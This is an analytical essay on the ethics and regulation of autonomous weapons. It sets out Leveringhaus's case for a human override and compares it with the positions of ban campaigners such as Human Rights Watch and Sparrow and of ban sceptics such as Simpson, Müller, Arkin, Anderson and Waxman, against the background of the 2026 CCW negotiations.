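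*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, accepts that unreliability should affect how, when and where armies use these weapons, but denies that unreliability supports any blanket conclusion. It also argues that assessing a weapon's reliability requires considering who is using it and in what circumstances. Leveringhaus partly agrees, since he exempts extremely remote environments. But he tends to treat unpredictability as a fixed property of the technology, even though a weapon allowed to search one square mile for ten minutes is much more predictable than the same weapon roaming for a week.

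Leveringhaus's remaining worry is that autonomous weapons could stay dangerous after the fighting stops. Landmines and unexploded shells also go on killing people after a war, but an autonomous weapon could stay much readier for combat than either. If nobody is in contact with it, it is unclear how anyone would switch it off. Leveringhaus accepts that engineers may eventually solve this. A timer would help, and according to Cantrell some mines already go inert after a set period. But a timer only limits how long the danger lasts. An operator who realised on the second day that the weapon was attacking the wrong ships could not use it to stop the attacks.

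In 2014, Leveringhaus and Giacca recommended that an operator be able to override the weapon at any stage, which would help on both days. They added that genuine out-of-the-loop systems are "not desirable". They addressed this advice to manufacturers and the military, separately from their recommendations for states, so it is a design principle rather than a proposed law. In discussing the risk of hacking, they cited Iran's claim to have hacked an American drone in 2011 and landed it safely. They did not mention that the radio link an operator needs for an override also gives the enemy something to jam or hijack.

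### Who can call off the submarine?

A navy could operate Leveringhaus's hunter submarine under any of the three loop arrangements.

Suppose first that a human operator is in the loop. The submarine detects what seems to be an enemy vessel and reports it to the operator on shore. It attacks only if the operator gives the order, so holding fire requires no action. The operator might refuse because the other vessel appears to be in distress, or because a ceasefire began an hour ago. The operator can also reconsider until the torpedo is launched.

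With the operator on the loop, the submarine reports the contact and attacks unless somebody stops it. The operator can intervene only between the report's arrival and the launch, and may have no chance to do so if the report arrives late or another contact is keeping them busy.

When humans are out of the loop, the last person who can call off an autonomous submarine's attack is whoever sends it to sea. That person can cancel the mission until the submarine departs, but can't consider a particular enemy crew because the submarine hasn't found one yet. The submarine may keep looking for targets even if the war ends the following week.

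The navy has a reason to choose this last arrangement. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submarine that regularly reports to its operator has to come near the surface or put up an antenna, which makes it easier to find. Leveringhaus and Giacca also thought the high seas were among the places where autonomous weapons could most plausibly be lawful. Their override would therefore put a navy at the greatest disadvantage in one of the places where the law is least likely to require it.

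Leveringhaus classes the submarine among weapons that nobody programs to attack individuals, but his agency argument applies to it too, although he does not make the connection. A torpedo that sinks a crewed submarine will probably kill everyone on board. A human captain might let a crippled vessel go, so the loss that concerns Leveringhaus when a machine targets soldiers is just as real here.

### A reconstruction of his standard

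Leveringhaus admitted in 2022 that an on-the-loop operator's ability to override an attack may be "vanishingly small". If so, he infers, autonomous weapons are less morally distinctive, and many established weapons are worse than people assume. But the admission also undermines his 2014 recommendation, because a manufacturer could satisfy it with an override that works at every stage but gives the operator only half a second to use it.

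Leveringhaus's standard, as reconstructed from these texts, would be that someone can stop the weapon at any stage, including during an individual attack, and can switch it off when the fighting ends. That person would also need enough time and information to make a real decision. He never states this condition, but without it an override would not preserve the chance to reconsider that he values. The standard is stricter than the Dutch one, because good planning does not let anyone change their mind later. It is looser than a rule that a human must order every attack, because he objects to systems without an override but not to supervised systems in themselves. He might accept an exception in extremely remote places, though the loss of human agency would still need justifying.

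Paragraph 36 of the CCW draft partly achieves this. The ability to deactivate a weapon answers his worry about regaining control, and limits on area and duration reduce the risk of accidents. It is less clear whether anyone must be able to call off a particular attack, especially if other states share Türkiye's view that the text requires no constant control. A navy might then claim to comply because it could switch off its submarine at the next scheduled contact, even if the submarine had sunk a ship three days earlier.

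## Where he parts from ban advocates and from sceptics of a ban

Leveringhaus wants somebody to be able to stop an autonomous weapon at any stage, which puts him between campaigners for a ban and sceptics of one. The campaigners want a treaty that also prohibits weapons that target people, supervised or not. Some philosophers and lawyers among the sceptics would accept weapons that nobody can stop, as long as they kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.

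### The campaigners' case

Human Rights Watch rests its case on law, accountability and dignity. In its press release *UN* (2025), Mary Wareham says that autonomous weapons "will invariably violate" humanitarian and human rights law. The organisation expects police as well as armies to use them. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it argues that most of the risks these weapons pose infringe human rights law, which also applies in peacetime.

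Human Rights Watch (2015) warned that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel might all escape liability for an unlawful killing. A court would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable behaviour of a machine the operator could not understand, and victims who sued the programmer would also face obstacles.

Campaigners give most weight to dignity. In an April 2018 statement to the CCW, Human Rights Watch listed legal, technical and security objections but said that the moral ones "trump all". It appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law under which states should consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. As recent signs of that conscience, it mentioned AI experts who had threatened to boycott a Korean research institute if it developed autonomous weapons, and thousands of Google employees who had objected to a military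 project. Stop Killer Robots (2025) describes the wrong as "digital dehumanisation". The weapon senses a person as data points and cannot understand what it means to end a life. Its data may also be biased, which would make people from already marginalised groups more likely to die.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow offers a more careful version in *Robots and respect* (2016). He accepts that within a limited area autonomous weapons might identify tanks, aircraft or warships at least as reliably as people do, but he would still object to them. Following Thomas Nagel, he thinks the duty to spare civilians rests on respect, which requires an attacker, even in war, to relate to the enemy as a person and consider whether killing that person is permissible. He objects that nobody considers this when a machine selects the target.

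Sparrow himself points out the weakness in this argument, which is that it works best if the robot is the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, and that officer can respect the enemy as much as one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. He therefore relies on convention instead, arguing that disrespect depends partly on what a society regards as disrespectful. Mutilating a corpse, for example, is a war crime even though the dead feel nothing. A survey found strong public hostility to killer robots, which Sparrow interprets as a belief that sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". He admits that this is a much weaker foundation than critics would like, but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

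### How the demand changed

In its 2018 statement, Human Rights Watch said the campaign saw requiring meaningful human control and prohibiting autonomous weapons as "two sides of the same coin", as long as the control was truly meaningful. Human Rights Watch wanted a protocol banning the weapons by the end of 2019.

By 2020 the two demands had become separate. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, published that year, proposes a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets using sensors. The treaty would prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select human targets. All other weapons that select their own targets would have to stay under meaningful human control. Under the second prohibition, a sentry gun that finds people by their body heat would be illegal even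 if a sergeant stood beside it with a hand on the switch.

The draft that states discussed in 2026 did not prohibit weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch asked for such a prohibition in January. In August, Stop Killer Robots criticised states in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) for not addressing anti-personnel systems and wrote, "These must be prohibited." By September, Human Rights Watch was willing to leave the prohibition for the negotiations and urged states to adopt the draft anyway.

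The campaign's current demand is narrower than the blanket ban Leveringhaus rejected in 2013, because it would allow a properly controlled anti-tank weapon. The demand would also turn the ethical advice he and Giacca gave in 2014 about human targets into law. Campaigners want this because they think a machine should never select a person to kill. Leveringhaus's firmest objection in 2022 was instead that machines cannot tell who is a combatant, a problem that a better machine could overcome.

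### Leveringhaus on dignity

To test the dignity argument, Leveringhaus assumes a machine that identifies combatants accurately. Under just war theory, combatants have no moral claim against being attacked in battle, and states may use them as instruments to a degree that would be wrong with civilians. Critics reply that a machine still should not decide which combatants die. Suppose it finds three enemy soldiers and attacks the first, and no one can explain why it selected him. Leveringhaus compares this with an artilleryman who fires a mortar at enemy positions. The shell may kill any of the soldiers nearby or none, and often the only explanation for a soldier's death is that he was a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus argues that if the artilleryman does not violate the dignity of a soldier killed this way, the machine does not violate the dignity of the soldier it kills.

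A human gunner, unlike a machine, at least knows what a life is worth. Leveringhaus doubts that modern war meets this condition, given how little NATO's pilots over Kosovo saw of the people they bombed. He thinks the complaint about cruelty mostly concerns the payload. He would find a robot with a flamethrower repugnant, but he finds it hard to say that a legitimate munition becomes cruel when a machine delivers it. He concludes that either all these forms of killing threaten dignity, which would support pacifism, or none do.

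A defender of dignity doesn't have to accept those alternatives. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines without becoming pacifist, and Sparrow notes that comparing autonomous weapons with mines may only make people more uneasy about mines. The mortar comparison is also less exact than it looks, because a shell kills whoever is close by, whereas an autonomous weapon selects someone who matches a profile. If the profile is biased, the weapon will keep selecting the same kinds of people.

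The mortar example also doesn't answer Sparrow's argument from convention. Leveringhaus distrusts the "Yuck factor", but Sparrow claims that shared attitudes help determine what counts as disrespect, as they do with the treatment of the dead. But Sparrow's objection holds only as long as people keep those attitudes. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2017) suggest that people who come to accept driverless cars may expect to see the same technology in weapons.

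Leveringhaus's reply cannot be used to defend police robots. It depends on combatants having no claim against being attacked, and a demonstrator facing a police robot does have such a claim.

### Who answers for a machine's mistakes?

Sparrow was also one of the first to argue, in 2007, that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for harm a machine caused. He argued that the programmer could not foresee what the machine would do, and that blaming the machine is pointless. Leveringhaus thinks this argument "can be debunked relatively easily". He replies that a commander cannot know what the weapon will do at a given moment, but does know that it may do something unforeseen. Anyone who deploys it anyway imposes that risk on the people nearby and is responsible for doing so.

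He also replies that responsibility can concern the future, as when somebody has a duty to supervise a weapon. He notes that some philosophers hold that a killing is permissible because the target is liable to attack, whether or not anyone can hold the killer responsible. States, he adds, can pay for the damage they do. The United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians whom Staff Sergeant Robert Bales shot after leaving his base without authorisation.

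This is persuasive about moral blame, but Human Rights Watch is mostly worried about courts. A commander can be reckless without committing a crime that a prosecutor could prove, and Leveringhaus conceded in 2017 that long causal chains make war crimes hard to prosecute. The Bales case doesn't help him much, because the United States also charged Bales with murder, while the families of people killed by a robot might receive compensation and never see a trial.

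His main reply also works best for unreliable weapons. If a weapon passes years of testing and then fails once, the commander may have taken a reasonable risk, and there may be no one to blame.

### The case against a ban

Some defenders of the weapons accept that result. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller wrote *Killer Robots* (2014), a policy memo subtitled "Regulate, don't ban", which the Blavatnik School of Government published a month before Leveringhaus and Giacca's paper came out. They argue mainly that "We can spend treasure, to save blood." Other things being equal, they consider it as negligent not to develop autonomous weapons as to send infantry into battle without body armour.

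They would assign responsibility as we do for medicines. A doctor who prescribes a licensed drug according to the guidelines is not to blame for its side effects, and the licensing body has to make sure the drug is beneficial overall. For weapons, an international agency would set technical standards for distinction and proportionality, and national bodies would issue licences. A manufacturer that distributed a substandard weapon would be guilty of a war crime.

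Simpson and Müller set demanding conditions. A weapon would have to expose civilians to less risk than human soldiers do, because otherwise an army could protect its troops by shifting the danger onto foreign civilians. Even then, an army could use it to kill only if it had a compelling military reason to automate. They accept three such reasons: combat too fast for people, more machines than operators can control, and places where nobody can guarantee a communication link.

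The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of the humanitarian case. As Sparrow summarises it, Arkin expects robots to behave better than soldiers because they can take greater risks to confirm a target, have better sensors and feel no fear or anger. On Arkin's view, robots only have to do better than human soldiers, whose conduct in Iraq he found quite poor. Sparrow thinks this is the wrong standard. If soldiers deliberately or negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants, he argues, it is no excuse that others typically kill three. Leveringhaus doesn't make Sparrow's argument, since he allows that saving enough lives could justify using the machines.

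Anderson and Waxman add that existing law is enough, since it already requires states to review new weapons and few weapons have a treaty of their own. They point out that a machine need not be able to apply the law by itself, because its operators could set it to hold fire whenever it detects a civilian. They want the rules to judge weapons by their effects, with no built-in preference for humans over machines. In their view, formal negotiations that start too early lock states into rigid positions, so the leading military powers should first work out common standards informally.

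### Leveringhaus's replies to the sceptics

Leveringhaus puts the burden of proof on those who defend autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller accept part of that burden, since they would license only weapons that do better than humans. But any improvement would apparently satisfy them, while Leveringhaus wants a large one. Leveringhaus also disagrees with them about communications. Simpson and Müller treat an unreliable link as a reason to let a machine kill, but the override that Leveringhaus and Giacca want is least likely to work when the link is unreliable.

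His best reply to Arkin is that machines are not like-for-like replacements for soldiers. Frightened or vengeful soldiers tend to commit their crimes on patrol, at checkpoints and in people's homes, where someone has to distinguish combatants from civilians. Leveringhaus says machines cannot do that, and a robot that destroys radar stations will not prevent a massacre in a village. This reply is weaker against Simpson and Müller, whose example is a weapon that recognises tanks by their heat. If it hit tanks more accurately than a pilot, it could save civilians without replacing any infantry.

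Leveringhaus replies that an armed system can do more damage than any single soldier. His reply would be stronger if it were about copied software, because every robot running the same software may make a mistake that a soldier would make alone, such as taking a child for a threat.

Leveringhaus does not directly discuss the claim that existing law is enough, but his worry about covert operations counts against it. A stealthy autonomous weapon needs no contact with its operator, so a government could use one to destroy a research facility abroad without the public finding out. He warns that such small-scale uses of force can fall below the threshold of war and outside the usual rules. In the legal reviews that Anderson and Waxman rely on, states assess whether a weapon can comply with the law of armed conflict, so a parliament would not learn from them that its government had used one.

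### What would settle the disagreement?

| | Ban advocates | Leveringhaus | Sceptics of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is killing by machine wrong in itself? | Yes | No, but it involves a moral loss | Not if it clearly reduces the harm of war |
| Can engineers make the weapons predictable enough? | Sometimes, and the law should prohibit the rest | Not for the foreseeable future | Possibly, depending on the weapon and the setting |
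| Could states define a ban and keep to it? | Yes, as they did with blinding lasers | Doubtful for a blanket ban | Unlikely, at least if they try too early |

Casualty figures can't settle whether machine killing is wrong in itself for someone who believes that a machine must never select a person to kill. They would matter to Leveringhaus, and the humanitarian case would fail if the weapons saved nobody. But the figures would have to show that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than remotely operated ones do when attacking similar targets. Infantry are the wrong comparison because, as Simpson and Müller point out, remotely operated weapons already keep soldiers out of danger, and they leave the decision to a person. Sparrow's argument from convention depends instead on whether people still see death by robot as especially disrespectful, which surveys of soldiers and of civilians in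 war zones could show.

The sides are closer on whether autonomous weapons can be predictable enough. Human Rights Watch would prohibit complex systems whose machine learning produces unpredictable or inexplicable effects, which implies that other systems could be predictable enough. The ICRC warns that adding AI "exponentially increases unpredictability". Leveringhaus concedes that engineers may eventually overcome the technology's limitations. Anderson and Waxman consider the question open and cite Arkin's view that people should test it by trying to build such machines.

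Tests could change minds on all sides, though not Sparrow's, since he objects even to reliable weapons. He describes difficult cases, such as a warship too damaged to fight, which may have the same radar profile as an intact one. In 2016 he found it hard to imagine a computer telling the two apart without human-level general intelligence. He wrote that before the current generation of AI models, so it is a poor basis for predicting that machines never will. Even so, good results on a test range would not be enough, because a real enemy will try to fool the weapon. Armed forces also have an incentive to tolerate errors that harm foreign civilians, as Simpson and Müller recognise, so independent tests would be more convincing than an army's own.

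A treaty that prohibits only some autonomous weapons can manage the problem of defining them, but compliance is harder to ensure. Human Rights Watch cites the CCW protocol of 1995, which banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them and did not prevent laser eye surgery. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that blinding lasers are a narrower class of weapon. Their use also leaves blinded soldiers as evidence, whereas a drone that selects its own target leaves the same crater as a piloted one and may differ from it only in software. To enforce either a ban or the regulation that Leveringhaus prefers, inspectors would need records from inside the weapon, such as the "black boxes" that he and Giacca proposed.

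It is also uncertain which states would join a treaty. Anderson and Waxman expected an early treaty to fail, and the November 2026 conference proved them right, at least within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots describes a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, a proposal for a protocol leads to a negotiating conference if at least 65 parties agree. Halfway through the November conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But supporting one in principle is easier than negotiating it without Russia and the United States.

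Human Rights Watch expects a clear ban to create a stigma that influences even states outside the treaty. If those states held back from deploying autonomous weapons, the sceptics would have reason to reconsider, and so would Leveringhaus, whose 2014 objections were largely practical. If they deployed the weapons freely, campaigners would have to consider whether weaker rules accepted by the major powers would protect more people. Activists told Associated Press in November that drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet widely.
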